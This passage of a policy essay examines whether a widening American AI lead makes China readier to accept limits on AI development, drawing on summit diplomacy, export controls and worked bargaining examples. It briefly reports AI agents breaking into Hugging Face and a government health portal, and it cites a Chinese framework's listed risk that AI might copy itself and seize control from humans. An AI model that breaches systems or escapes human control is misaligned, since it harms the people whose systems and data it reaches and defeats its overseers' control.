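Counting only signed treaties creates the opposite problem, because it leaves out trailing states that wanted a deal and could not get one. Suppose trailing states are willing to sign in 50 of 100 disputes with a small lead and in 90 of 100 with a large one. If leaders agree in 60% of those cases when the lead is small but only 10% when it is large, the result is 30 treaties with a small lead and nine with a large one. Trailing states in this example become much more willing as the lead grows, but someone who counted treaties would conclude that they become less willing.

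The same bias affects the nuclear record. The Soviet Union signed its first limits on long-range missiles in 1972, when it was close to parity, but that may also have been when the United States was most willing to offer terms the Soviets could accept. Internal papers help separate the two explanations because they were not written for the other side. The Soviet background paper of 1986, for example, shows that the wish to delay American space-based defences was more than propaganda. No comparable Russian or Chinese papers are public for the drafts of 2008 and 2014.

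## Has China become readier to discuss limits as the American lead has changed?

China and the United States held a single inconclusive meeting on AI risks in 2024. By the end of November 2026 they had set up a dialogue, agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents and, according to the American side, reached an understanding on military use. None of these steps limits how fast either country develops AI. Over the same period the American lead both widened and narrowed, so the talks are only a weak test of whether falling further behind makes China more willing to accept limits.

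### The talks and the gap side by side

| Date | What the two governments did | Gap reported for about that time |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Held their first formal talks on AI risks, in Geneva | One to two years, by a common Chinese estimate |
| November 2024 | Agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons | About four months, judging by reasoning models |
| May 2026 | Agreed in Beijing to hold a dialogue on AI | Eight months (CAISI); 9% on LiveBench |
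| September 2026 | Set up the dialogue and agreed to create an incident channel | 3% on LiveBench |
| November 2026 | Discussed human control of AI in Shenzhen | Six to seven months (Epoch AI); 28% on the Artificial Analysis index |

These figures measure the gap in different ways, and only the fall from 9% to 3% uses the same measure throughout. The November 2024 figure could only be calculated later, because it is the time between OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1, which was released in January 2025. The estimate of one to two years comes from DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, who told a Chinese interviewer in July 2024 that people often gave that estimate.

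At the Geneva talks, American officials raised concerns about China's misuse of AI, and Chinese officials objected to American restrictions on their AI industry. The two sides issued no joint statement and held no second round before President Biden left office. In November 2024, Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in Lima, Peru, that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The White House included the agreement in its written account of the meeting, though it required little change from either country, since neither had announced plans to hand that decision to a machine.

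The subject came up again when President Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. On 19 May, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said the two leaders had agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI, according to People's Daily's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Specialists interviewed for DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* were uncertain how much the new channels would achieve.

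The next discussion took place alongside trade talks on 20 September, when Vice-Premier He Lifeng met the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, in New York. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) gives most of its space to the trade talks and one sentence to AI. Xi then made a state visit to Washington, and the two governments announced the dialogue and the incident channel.

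The American and Chinese announcements, quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are almost identical. Both describe the dialogue's purpose as exchanging views on risks and benefits, but the White House called it the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and the Chinese State Council called it the "AI Dialogue". Trump uses "super intelligence" as a new name for AI in general, so the American title doesn't mean that the two countries are negotiating over superintelligence in the usual sense.

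China's state news agency, Xinhua, reported in *Urgent* (2026) that the next round of talks would be in November. On 10 November Bessent said the coming Trump–Xi meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

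Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November, but it is less clear whether their officials held the planned exchange. Two later accounts of the summit's results on AI, AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) and VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, mention neither a separate session nor any exchange of testing methods. The officials may have met without publicity, or the leaders' conversation may have replaced the exchange.

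Trade officials were more visible. A new working group on agriculture met in Beijing on 23 and 24 November, and China's Commerce Ministry announced what it had discussed, according to News' *China, US hold 1st farm trade talks under Board of Trade* (2026). George Chen, a consultant who was in Shenzhen for the summit, told The Straits Times that farm trade was easier to advance than AI or chip controls, and that both sides might want to start with something easy (*Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

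### How much China has accepted

Talking about AI risks commits a government to very little, and reporting incidents commits it to somewhat more. A government that agrees to restrict how it uses AI gives up some freedom of action but can still develop the technology as fast as it likes, which it could not do under a slowdown. Since 2024, China has moved from talking about risks towards agreeing to restrict use, though how far it has moved depends on details the Chinese and American governments have yet to settle.

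One example is the channel that the US and China plan to use for sharing reports of AI incidents. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thinks both governments would first have to require their own AI companies to report serious incidents, then agree on which ones to pass on (VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*). He suggests that an AI agent breaking into websites in either country might trigger a report. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, expects the channel to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

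Some of this would be useful to a later slowdown. A government that makes its companies report incidents learns more about what they are building, and technical staff who handle alerts could later help to check compliance. But Triolo also expects the channel to last only if it protects sensitive information. Coe and Vaynman describe a more severe form of this problem, in which states refuse monitoring because it would reveal too much. An incident report reveals far less than an inspection, so China's acceptance of the channel is weak evidence that it would let inspectors into its data centres.

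Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not act alone in major military actions. If this understanding holds, it would go further than the 2024 commitment on nuclear weapons. But it is much less firm because, as VOA points out, it appears in none of the written statements released after the meeting.

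Trump's account was vaguer than Bessent's. iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil* reports that Trump said he and Xi both saw at least minimal safeguards as positive. When a reporter asked what those would be, he replied that they had not discussed definitions. In the Chinese account, Xi called in general terms for AI to remain under human control. The evidence for a specific promise about military operations therefore comes mainly from one American official, who was listing the trip's achievements.

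If China did make that promise, the promise would apply to a use of AI in which China hopes to do well. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that the Chinese military has sought to use AI to make decisions faster than its opponents can. A rule on human involvement would slow those decisions if it were strict, but not if an officer could satisfy it by approving whatever the machine recommends. Liao warns that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations unless the two sides define which decisions must stay with humans.

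### Bessent's claim that the lead makes talks possible

In a CNBC interview during the May summit, Bessent said that the United States could discuss AI with China "because we are in the lead", and doubted that the two countries would be having the same discussions if China were as far ahead (Avcioglu, *US can hold AI talks with China*, 2026).

This resembles the incentive argument, but Bessent did not say that China had agreed to talk because it was losing. He may have meant that the United States can safely talk while it is ahead, which fits his second remark better. Under the incentive argument, the United States would be eager to talk if China led, because it would then be the trailing state. Bessent's doubt makes sense only if he thinks that a leading China would refuse to talk or that a trailing United States would rather race, and neither view supports the idea that being behind makes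 a state willing to talk.

The United States was ahead at every meeting from 2024 onwards, so the fact that it was ahead cannot explain why the later meetings achieved more than the first. A change in the size of the lead could, but the figures fit that explanation poorly. By Liang's account, the gap looked longest in 2024, when the talks achieved least. Between May and September 2026, when China agreed to the dialogue and the incident channel, the gap on LiveBench fell by two-thirds.

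Bessent also had reasons to credit the American lead. He headed the American side in the talks and wanted to keep the lead whatever their outcome. In June he called China getting ahead America's "biggest risk" on AI (Seth (2026), in *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). By mid-September he was open to discussing "shared risks" (Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Scoop*). After Shenzhen he argued that a technological lead was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. He seems to have regarded talks and competition as separate, and told CNBC that competition would not affect the military understanding.

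### Sacks's claim that China would refuse

David Sacks, co-chair of Trump's council of advisers on science and technology and a former White House AI adviser, drew the opposite conclusion about China. In September 2026, Amodei called for AI companies to "pace the frontier", and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed. Sacks replied that the companies were free to slow down by themselves, but he thought China "very unlikely to join a global agreement", according to Asianet Newsable's *AI Debate*.

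Sacks's post predicts that China would refuse a slowdown but cites no Chinese decision, though the claim is sometimes put as if China had already refused. China could not have refused without an offer, and the published descriptions of the dialogue cover risks, benefits and incidents but not the pace of development. Washington was unlikely to make such an offer. Sacks told CBS News, in *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026), that worry about AI was "becoming a panic". In June he had opposed strict regulation, arguing that the United States was "only six to nine months ahead" and that every month counted (Fox Business' *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*).

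Trump was more hostile to slowing down than Sacks. In September he called opposition to AI and data centres a "sick conspiracy" that pleased only China, and wrote "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", according to Asianet Newsable's *White House says AI fears 'overblown', puts onus on tech companies*. After that month's summit he said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. In Shenzhen he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, though he said AI had some bad elements that needed watching.

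Trump believed China would welcome an American slowdown, while Sacks believed China would not sign an agreement to slow both countries. Both beliefs can be true, because China could welcome an American slowdown and still refuse a freeze that bound both countries, as in the earlier example with invented numbers. Neither man discussed a common ceiling.

Sacks's advice is therefore in tension with his concern about China. If OpenAI and Anthropic slowed down voluntarily while China signed nothing, China would get the kind of slowdown it should like best. Sacks might answer that any voluntary pause would be short and would make the companies' products more reliable.

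Americans also disagree about what the United States should do as the gap narrows. Sacks uses the narrowing gap to argue for light regulation. In *An open letter to David Sacks*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus accepts that China is catching up but argues that the United States should at least consider working with it. A change in the lead can therefore affect both what the United States offers China and what China would accept, and it is hard for outsiders to separate the two effects.

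### What Chinese officials and commentators ask for

Chinese leaders have mostly asked for access to technology and a say in the rules. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a global AI cooperation organisation and warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. On 28 September 2026 Guo Jiakun called the AI dialogue with the United States an "important pathway" for global governance and repeated that China wants the United Nations to play a central role, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*.

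Xi made a similar case to Trump in person on 24 September. He said the two countries should exchange views on risks and prevent misuse together, but should also each use their own strengths instead of putting up barriers against each other (Sputnik's *China, US Can Continue Dialogue on AI to Weigh Risks, Benefits* (2026), quoting the Chinese Foreign Ministry). Export controls are the most obvious barrier. Xi acknowledged that the two countries were competing but saw more room for cooperation.

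In Shenzhen, Xi called for the two countries to guard against the safety risks of AI and ensure that it always remains under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), which relied on Xinhua. The change in wording since September, from misuse by people to human control, may reflect growing concern about what AI might do on its own, but two sentences from official summaries are weak evidence of a change of mind.

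Before the incidents of 2026, part of the Chinese state had already written down the main argument for a slowdown, that humans could lose control of AI. In September 2024 a Chinese standards committee published the first AI Safety Governance Framework, a list of risks and countermeasures drawn up under the country's internet regulator. One of the risks was that AI might in future acquire resources by itself, copy itself and try to take control from humans. A revised version a year later made preventing loss of control one of its principles. The framework is guidance rather than law, and officials can list a risk without expecting it soon.

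None of these statements asks the United States to develop AI more slowly. If the incentive argument is right, we would expect a state that believed it was losing to make that request. The Soviet Union repeatedly made such a request about space weapons in the 1980s, in draft treaties and internal papers.

China may be silent for several reasons. Its leaders may not think they are losing. They may think better chips would help them more than a slower America. They may also fear looking weak, as Russia did after it proposed a halt to armaments in 1898. And they may expect Trump to refuse, so that asking would gain them only propaganda. China's response to a real offer would depend partly on which of these reasons is true. It might accept if it had kept quiet to hide weakness, but probably not if it expected to catch up.

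Commentators in China are freer to discuss these subjects, though their views are not government policy. In a Global Times article on the Shenzhen summit, Wu Xinbo of Fudan University in Shanghai said the leaders had reached consensus on a range of issues and that working teams should now put it into practice. He Weiwen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, complained about US Commerce Department rules, issued on 16 November, that restrict remote access to advanced chips, and he wanted the United States to take concrete steps to undo the damage. Neither man mentions a limit on AI development in these quotations.

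Fudan University (2026), in an assessment by its centre for AI governance, considered the long-term prospects for cooperation on AI promising and thought the May summit had moved the subject into a more practical framework. The state newspaper China Daily also published two encouraging articles, *Experts see scope for China-US cooperation on AI risks* (2026) on the day Xi met Trump in Washington, and *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026), about a discussion at Brookings, in October. This favourable coverage suggests that Beijing wanted the dialogue to look worthwhile, but it doesn't indicate support for a slowdown, because nobody had proposed one.

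Chinese officials might well see a freeze in place, which would keep China second, as another American attempt to hold their country back, since they have long described the chip controls that way. They would find it harder to say the same of a common ceiling. Most public argument about slowing down doesn't distinguish between the two, so a Chinese speaker who rejects "a slowdown" may be rejecting only the freeze.

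### Whether China's leaders think they are behind

The evidence about whether China's leaders recognise the American lead is mostly indirect, and the two views given here are inferences by Americans. Chris McGuire, a former American National Security Council official, thinks that China is close enough to the United States to believe it can catch up, and that this complicates any talks on cooperation. He suspects that the modest results of the September summit may be close to the most the relationship allows. Kokotajlo also believes that Chinese leaders think time is on their side.

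Chinese model developers have been fairly frank about being behind. In his 2024 interview, Liang argued that the real gap was between American originality and Chinese imitation, and that DeepSeek's main constraint was the ban on advanced chips rather than money. In January 2026 Justin Lin, then the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, told a conference in Beijing that a Chinese company had less than a 20% chance of overtaking the leading American ones within three to five years.

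Lin's figure is close to the 18% chance of arriving first for a state six months behind in the worked example, though he was talking about companies, not a decisive advantage. Laboratory leaders also have a reason to stress their disadvantages when they want more chips or money from the state. Even so, an official who listens to them would find it hard to believe that the two countries are level.

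An official who relied on the 3% figure in China Daily might more easily believe that China would catch up. Officials who expected this would have less reason to want a deal, even while China was behind.

China's behaviour over chips suggests confidence, or at least patience. After Shenzhen, Bessent said that Chinese companies had ordered few H200s, the most advanced Nvidia chip they could buy under licence, because they were trying to build their own supply. He thought they were "probably many years behind" in doing so. A government that believed it was about to lose a decisive race would probably take every good chip on offer. Beijing seems willing to forgo some computing power now to become independent later. That would make sense if it expects a long contest or fears that Washington will cut off supplies again. However, Bessent's account is one-sided, and the low orders may also reflect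 uncertainty about the licences.

It is also unclear whether Chinese leaders are competing to build superintelligence. Johnson's analysis of the party's planning, mentioned earlier, gives some reason to think they are. But the government's most prominent recent AI policy, the "AI Plus" plan of August 2025, focuses on adoption, aiming for smart devices and AI agents to reach more than 70% of their potential users by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. Leaders who cared mainly about adoption could accept that their models were months behind without feeling that they were losing.

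Such a leadership would have little reason to make concessions to get an agreement that stopped the race. It might still accept a limit set well above the capabilities of the models it wants to use, because that limit would barely affect its plans.

The September summit provides no evidence on this point. Trump claimed that Xi seemed to like the term "super intelligence". The Chinese Foreign Ministry said only that it attached importance to the American position and respected the American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. The State Council kept "AI" in its own text.

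### Other explanations for the change

China's greater readiness to talk has at least two other plausible causes. One is fear of the technology. In July 2026, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. These incidents came after the agreement in principle in May and before the dialogue and incident channel in September, and a channel for reporting incidents is an obvious response to them.

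Greater fear of disaster could have much the same effect on a trailing state as a longer lead for its rival. In the worked example, a state six months behind gains 5.3 more from a common ceiling if it comes to think that the chance of disaster is 40% instead of 20%, and 5.2 more if it instead falls another three months behind. An observer who saw only that the state had become more willing to sign could not tell which had happened.

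The worked example also suggests that the lead changed too little during 2026 to test the three possible answers. Most estimates given in months put the lead between six and nine. In the example, widening the lead from six months to nine raises the gain from a common ceiling from 28.8 to 34.0 and lowers the gain from a freeze in place from 16.8 to 16.0. Diplomatic statements are far too imprecise to reveal such small differences, and the estimates of the lead are uncertain by months.

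Trade is the other plausible cause. The September announcement on AI was one of eight points of consensus, alongside a plan for mutual tariff cuts covering $30 billion of goods. At the summits, the two countries also extended a trade truce to 10 January 2027, and the same negotiators handled trade and AI. Agreeing to talk about AI is a small concession for a government that wants lower tariffs, and China might have made it whether it was six months behind the United States in AI or level with it.

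China also wanted the United States to accept its description of their relationship as one of "strategic stability". Arms Control Today's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China* treats the phrase as a Chinese attempt to frame relations in general, including politics and economics. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the May summit adopted the phrase. An AI dialogue helps give that description substance, which is another reason, unrelated to the American lead, for China to want one.

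New American chip restrictions did not immediately stop China from discussing AI safety, even though they worsened its position in AI. China's foreign and commerce ministries both objected to the rules of 16 November, but three days later Xi still called for closer coordination on AI safety. The rules did not obviously make China more accommodating either, though three days is too short a time to judge their effect.

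China's response to an actual offer would be better evidence than further statements of principle. If Beijing refused a common ceiling, fear of permanent second place would be an unlikely explanation, because China could still catch up under the ceiling. If Beijing accepted a ceiling but rejected a freeze, that would suggest the terms matter more than the size of the American lead. Trump and Xi planned to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, but the main issue left unresolved after Shenzhen was tariffs.

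## Would widening the lead on purpose bring an agreement closer?

A 12-month American lead could arise because an American laboratory finds a better training method, or because the United States cuts China off from advanced chips. China might respond differently in each case. Chinese leaders would learn something about American intentions from a cutoff, and they would have a stronger reason to build their own chip supply. So even if states that are further behind are more willing to sign an agreement, deliberately widening the gap may not make China more willing.

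### The case for maximum pressure

McGuire makes the fullest case for widening the lead as a route to an agreement in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, before the Beijing summit of May 2026. He argues that if China expects to close an eight-month gap, it will reject any limit that would prevent that. He therefore recommends that the United States talk to China about AI safety while tightening export controls as far as it can, a policy he calls "maximum pressure". He estimates that this could widen the lead to 18 or 24 months.

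McGuire expects the longer lead to make Chinese leaders more willing to negotiate an agreement and more likely to keep it. If they saw a wide and rapidly growing gap and regarded American AI as a grave threat, they would think even modest limits on the United States worth negotiating for. They would then keep the agreement for fear that the United States could use its better models to catch them cheating and punish them.

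The first of these is the incentive argument, with the added condition that China must expect the gap to keep growing. The second would help the United States trust China, but it would make the commitment problem worse for Beijing, because a leader strong enough to punish any Chinese violation would face no similar check on its own conduct.

As alternatives to widening the lead, McGuire rejects both letting China catch up and hoping for good faith, and waiting for an AI equivalent of the Cuban missile crisis. By his account, American and Soviet nuclear talks achieved nothing until that crisis, and the two countries signed a hotline agreement and a test ban nine months after it. But the United States already had a large lead in warheads before the crisis, so fear of a shared disaster seems to have done more than the lead to bring the two governments to agree.

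He also reports that Chinese military strategists see arms control as a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages, and that they think Soviet concessions contributed to Soviet decline. If the United States widened its lead and then proposed a treaty, it would be doing what those strategists expect.

Amodei's position is closer to keeping the lead than to widening it to apply pressure. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) proposes that AI companies admit independent evaluators, that companies in democracies agree on limits to the pace of development, and that democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Amodei expected coordinated pacing to give developers time for safety work without the United States losing its lead. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) summarises the international step as coordination with China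 on safety "while also holding the line on export controls". Anthropic likewise says the American task is largely to avoid squandering an existing advantage.

Amodei's summary lists coordination and chip controls together but doesn't present either as a means to the other. The controls still have a use in his plan. If American companies slowed down, the lead would shrink unless Chinese companies slowed down too, and chip controls could slow them without China's agreement.

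The plan may appeal less to Chinese officials. In the November essay, Amodei still opposes a pause, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". An official who read that could reasonably conclude that coordinating with the United States would leave China in second place.

### How far controls could widen the lead

McGuire's plan depends on tighter controls adding 10 to 16 months to the lead. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) predicts that controls alone will largely fail to slow China. Smugglers evade them, Chinese developers find ways to do more with fewer chips, and AI's benefits depend increasingly on how widely people use it rather than on who has the best model. Despite its title, the article says little about bargaining. But if its prediction is right, the controls would not widen the lead much, and maximum pressure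 would fail before any bargaining began.

The evidence for that prediction is mixed. Chatham House accepts that the controls limit Chinese companies' computing power, and American laboratories can adopt efficient methods too. McGuire says the loopholes are a policy choice that Washington could reverse. He estimates that China will produce about 2% as much AI computing power as American firms in 2026, which leaves its laboratories heavily dependent on foreign chips.

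Washington has approved many of those chips for Chinese companies. Kellerman's *Economic Statecraft on Chaos Mode* describes a day in December 2025 when American prosecutors announced they had stopped smugglers from sending at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips to China. A few hours later, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell H200s to approved Chinese customers. By the end of May 2026, his administration had approved shipments of nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies, according to Khaleej Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave feedback to US* (2026).

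The rule of 16 November 2026 tightened export controls instead. Data centres outside the United States now need a licence to rent Chinese companies more computing power than about 800 H100s provide, according to McGuire in ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand*. Training a leading model takes thousands of chips or more. Exporters also need licences to ship advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, which the US government considers likely smuggling routes. McGuire welcomed the rule but pointed out that Chinese companies could still rent chips inside the United States, where it does not apply.

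Before the rule, the Institute for Progress expected China to get nearly a third of its advanced computing power from rented overseas data centres by the end of 2027, and another 7% from smuggling, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026). By a rough calculation, if the United States eliminated both sources, China would have about 40% less computing power than forecast, and the American advantage would be about 1.7 times as large.

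Astral Codex Ten equates a tenfold advantage with one to two years of lead. On that scale, a 1.7-fold increase would add about three to five months, extending an eight-month lead to 11 to 13 months. This is close to ChinaTalk's earlier estimate that China would be 13 to 14 months behind without copying, renting and smuggling. Ending licensed sales and restricting chipmaking machines more tightly would add to the lead, and the effect might grow as models need more chips. But both estimates are well below 18 months, the lower end of McGuire's range.

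### What China can do in return

China can respond to export controls by replacing American chips with its own. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* judges that the Biden administration's controls "turbocharged" China's drive for technological self-reliance. However, selling China more chips might not have stopped that drive. GZERO Media's *The Trump-Xi summit can't escape the fallout of Nvidia's spygate* points out that China already depends on American chips and is still spending heavily on developing its own.

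China's response to the H200 supports that view. *Technology Restrictions Have Become a Central Instrument of Economic Statecraft* (Esposito and Sergi, 2026) says that Chinese companies had reportedly ordered more than two million H200s for 2026, but that Beijing would approve purchases only in exceptional circumstances. The shortage of orders that Bessent described in November may therefore reflect government policy more than a lack of demand.

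New controls can still speed up a policy that China would have followed anyway. The day after the November rule came out, shares in the Chinese AI developers MiniMax and Z.ai fell by more than 6% at their lowest, while shares in the chipmaker Semiconductor Manufacturing International rose by as much as 9%. Investors apparently expected the rule to hurt Chinese AI developers and help Chinese chipmakers. Brian Wong of the University of Hong Kong told The Business Times that China's priority was to end its dependence on the United States within two to three years, and that this timeline had accelerated.

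China is far from self-reliant in AI computing power. If it produces 2% as much as American firms and that figure doubles every year, it will reach 16% after three years. China's domestic production would then do little to weaken American leverage over a deal in 2027, but it could matter a lot for an agreement meant to last a decade.

Chinese leaders' expectations could weaken that leverage sooner. In the worked example, controls might push China from eight months behind to 18, but its leaders might expect their own chips to cut the gap to six months by the time it mattered. If so, their gain from a common ceiling would fall from 32.5 to 28.8, and the controls would have made them less willing to sign.

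**Suspicion.** China's foreign ministry responded to the November rule by accusing the United States of unjustifiably suppressing China's high-tech industries, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The commerce ministry called the rule a departure from the two leaders' consensus and threatened countermeasures, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). Chinese officials would probably object to any control, so these statements do not show that the rule changed their minds.

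But some Americans openly say they want to hold China back. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes slowing China's progress as a goal of the first broad controls in October 2022, and McGuire's proposal is explicitly meant to widen the gap. That would make it easier for Beijing to treat a proposed slowdown as one more control.

China can also retaliate by withholding materials that American industry needs. In December 2024, after the Biden administration widened its chip controls, China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. It restricted seven rare earth elements in April 2025 and extended those restrictions in October, according to Voice of America's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026). The April restrictions followed Trump's tariffs, so the 2024 ban is the clearest case of chip controls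 provoking a mineral ban.

China produces 99% of the world's primary low-purity gallium, and its export controls helped push Washington into backing down in the trade war of 2025, according to The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026). Trivium China Podcast's *Nobody Knows Where the Line Is, and That's the Problem*, an interview with the former American official Evan Medeiros, discusses why China prefers to restrict supplies tied to American national security rather than hit the wider economy.

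From late 2025, under a tacit bargain, Washington held off on new technology restrictions and China kept exporting critical minerals. The November rule put that bargain at risk, but China did not retaliate immediately. On 24 November it extended the suspension of its 2024 ban to 27 January 2027. Zhou Mi, a researcher at the commerce ministry, said China was being patient but might still act: "We do have many options" (Hindustan Times' *China plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia whiplash*).

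Pressure may have made Beijing more accommodating. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, said in NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* that China needed to stop the "spiral" of export controls, which gave it a reason to stay on good terms with Trump. But China's main concession was to keep supplying minerals, and its aim seems to have been to prevent further controls. After the summit, Trump announced "joint guardrails" on AI, according to WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers little results* (2026), but no limit on the pace of development.

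### A threat that ends with a deal

Goldstein and Salib recommended a joint American and Chinese laboratory in March 2025, but by October 2026 they had turned to pressure. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026), they assume that China will not agree to a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place. They argue that the United States must therefore be ready to use "the threat of throttling" to encourage a mutual deal. Throttling could mean restricting trade in general or the chips that Chinese AI depends on, and the bargaining logic is the same for both.

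A threat that ends when China signs an agreement works differently from a restriction that stays in place. Suppose the United States is eight months ahead, and a restriction would leave China 10 points worse off.

| American policy | Value to China of refusing | Value to China of a common ceiling | Gain from signing |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new restriction | 17.5 | 50 | 32.5 |
| Restriction only if China refuses | 7.5 | 50 | 42.5 |
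| Restriction whether or not China signs | 7.5 | 40 | 32.5 |

A conditional threat makes refusing worse without making the deal worse, so it adds the full 10 points to China's gain from agreeing. A lasting restriction lowers the value of both refusing and agreeing, so it adds nothing to that gain. Lasting chip controls might still add something, because a state that no longer has to race needs fewer chips and so would lose less from the controls under a deal.

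Existing export controls can also serve as a conditional threat if the United States offers to lift them once China signs an agreement, much as Nixon's supporters claimed to be using the Safeguard missile defences. McGuire, however, wants to keep export controls out of the talks, so the controls he proposes could influence China only by lengthening the US lead and by showing what the United States might do next.

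If Goldstein and Salib are right about second place, a threat also has to come with terms that let China catch up. In the worked example, a state 24 months behind loses 6.7 points by signing a freeze in place, and a 10-point threat would turn that loss into a gain of 3.3 points. But a government that signed because of the threat would want to leave the agreement as soon as it had its own chips.

China would have to believe that the United States would impose the restriction if talks failed and lift it if they succeeded. Trump's record gives it reason to doubt both. He allowed H200 sales without asking for any limit on Chinese AI. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reports that in the week of the November rule, he suggested the United States might sell China the more advanced Blackwell chips in two or three years. If Beijing can get better chips by waiting, it has little reason to accept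 limits on AI in exchange for them.

Congress could pass laws that make the threat of export controls more believable but also make it harder for a president to promise relief from them. In January 2026 a House committee advanced a bill that would give both chambers 30 days to review, and potentially block, each licence to export advanced chips to countries such as China. Democrats won both chambers in November, and GZERO Media expects Congress to add further controls to the annual defence bill.

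The type of restriction matters too. ChinaFile's *Chips and Soybeans* notes that China has reduced its dependence on the American market and is less vulnerable to tariff threats. A threat to its chip supply would probably do more, but it will lose force as China makes more of its own chips. Each new restriction could speed that up by giving Chinese companies another reason to buy from domestic suppliers. If the United States wants to trade its chip controls for an AI agreement, it may get more for them now than in five years.

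### How much willingness a wider lead would buy

The benefit of maximum pressure depends on whether the trailing state's motive has already levelled off. The table repeats the worked example with McGuire's figures, under different assumptions about the value of second place and the form of the agreement.

| Value of second place | Agreement | Gain at 8 months | Gain at 18 months | Gain at 24 months |
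|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 10 | Common ceiling | 32.5 | 40.2 | 41.3 |
| Starts at 10 and falls by 1 a month | Common ceiling | 38.1 | 54.2 | 60.4 |
| 40, dropping to 10 once the lead passes 18 months | Common ceiling | 11.7 | 16.8 | 41.3 |
| Always 10 | Freeze in place | 16.5 | 4.2 | −6.7 |

If second place is always worth 10, the motive is already near its maximum, and tripling the lead adds only 8.8 to China's willingness to agree. Distrust could easily cancel that gain. If an agreement is worth 50 to China when the United States keeps it and 5 when the United States breaks it, the gain disappears once China's confidence that the United States will keep it falls by about 20 percentage points.

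Pressure looks better if second place keeps getting worse as the lead grows. The same increase in the lead then adds 22.3, and confidence would have to fall by about 50 points to cancel it. If second place becomes much worse only after 18 months, the increase adds 29.7, almost all of it at the end. A policy that stopped before 18 months would have most of the drawbacks of maximum pressure and little of the benefit.

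The chip figures suggest that closing the rental and smuggling loopholes would widen the lead from eight months to around 13 at most. That would add between 3.6 and 9.6 to the gain from a common ceiling, depending on the assumption. A fall in confidence of 8 to 21 percentage points would cancel that increase. Nobody has measured how much chip controls reduce Chinese trust, but a fall of that size seems quite possible.

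A wider lead makes a freeze less attractive to China, so an American government that widened its lead to get an agreement should plan to offer a common ceiling instead. That might be hard, because the government would have to persuade Congress to let China catch up after it had faced Chinese retaliation and opposition from its own chip companies to build a 24-month lead.

### Controls that have other purposes

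Many supporters of chip controls would keep the controls even if they made an agreement less likely. The November rule's stated purpose was to keep sensitive computing power from uses that threaten national security, according to NDTV Profit's *China Threatens Countermeasures After US Shuts Its 'Rent-A-Chip' Loophole*. In GZERO Media's view, the administration also wanted to calm public anger over Nvidia chips reaching China. Neither aim involves an agreement to slow AI, so China's reaction to the rule is a poor test of McGuire's strategy.

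The military argument for controls is similar. Matt Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser, told Congress that selling H200 chips would "supercharge Beijing's military modernization", including in nuclear weapons design, cyber warfare and drones. If he is right, controls could be worthwhile even if China never signs an agreement. Supporters who also want China to slow down still need to weigh these benefits against a lower chance of agreement.

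The downsides of widening the lead are hard to weigh without a clear goal. Kellerman cites an American government audit of sanctions and export controls against Russia, which found that agencies had set no measurable targets and so could not tell how well the measures were working. McGuire, who wants the United States to expand its lead as much as possible and seek an agreement later, likewise doesn't specify how large a lead would be enough to start making offers.
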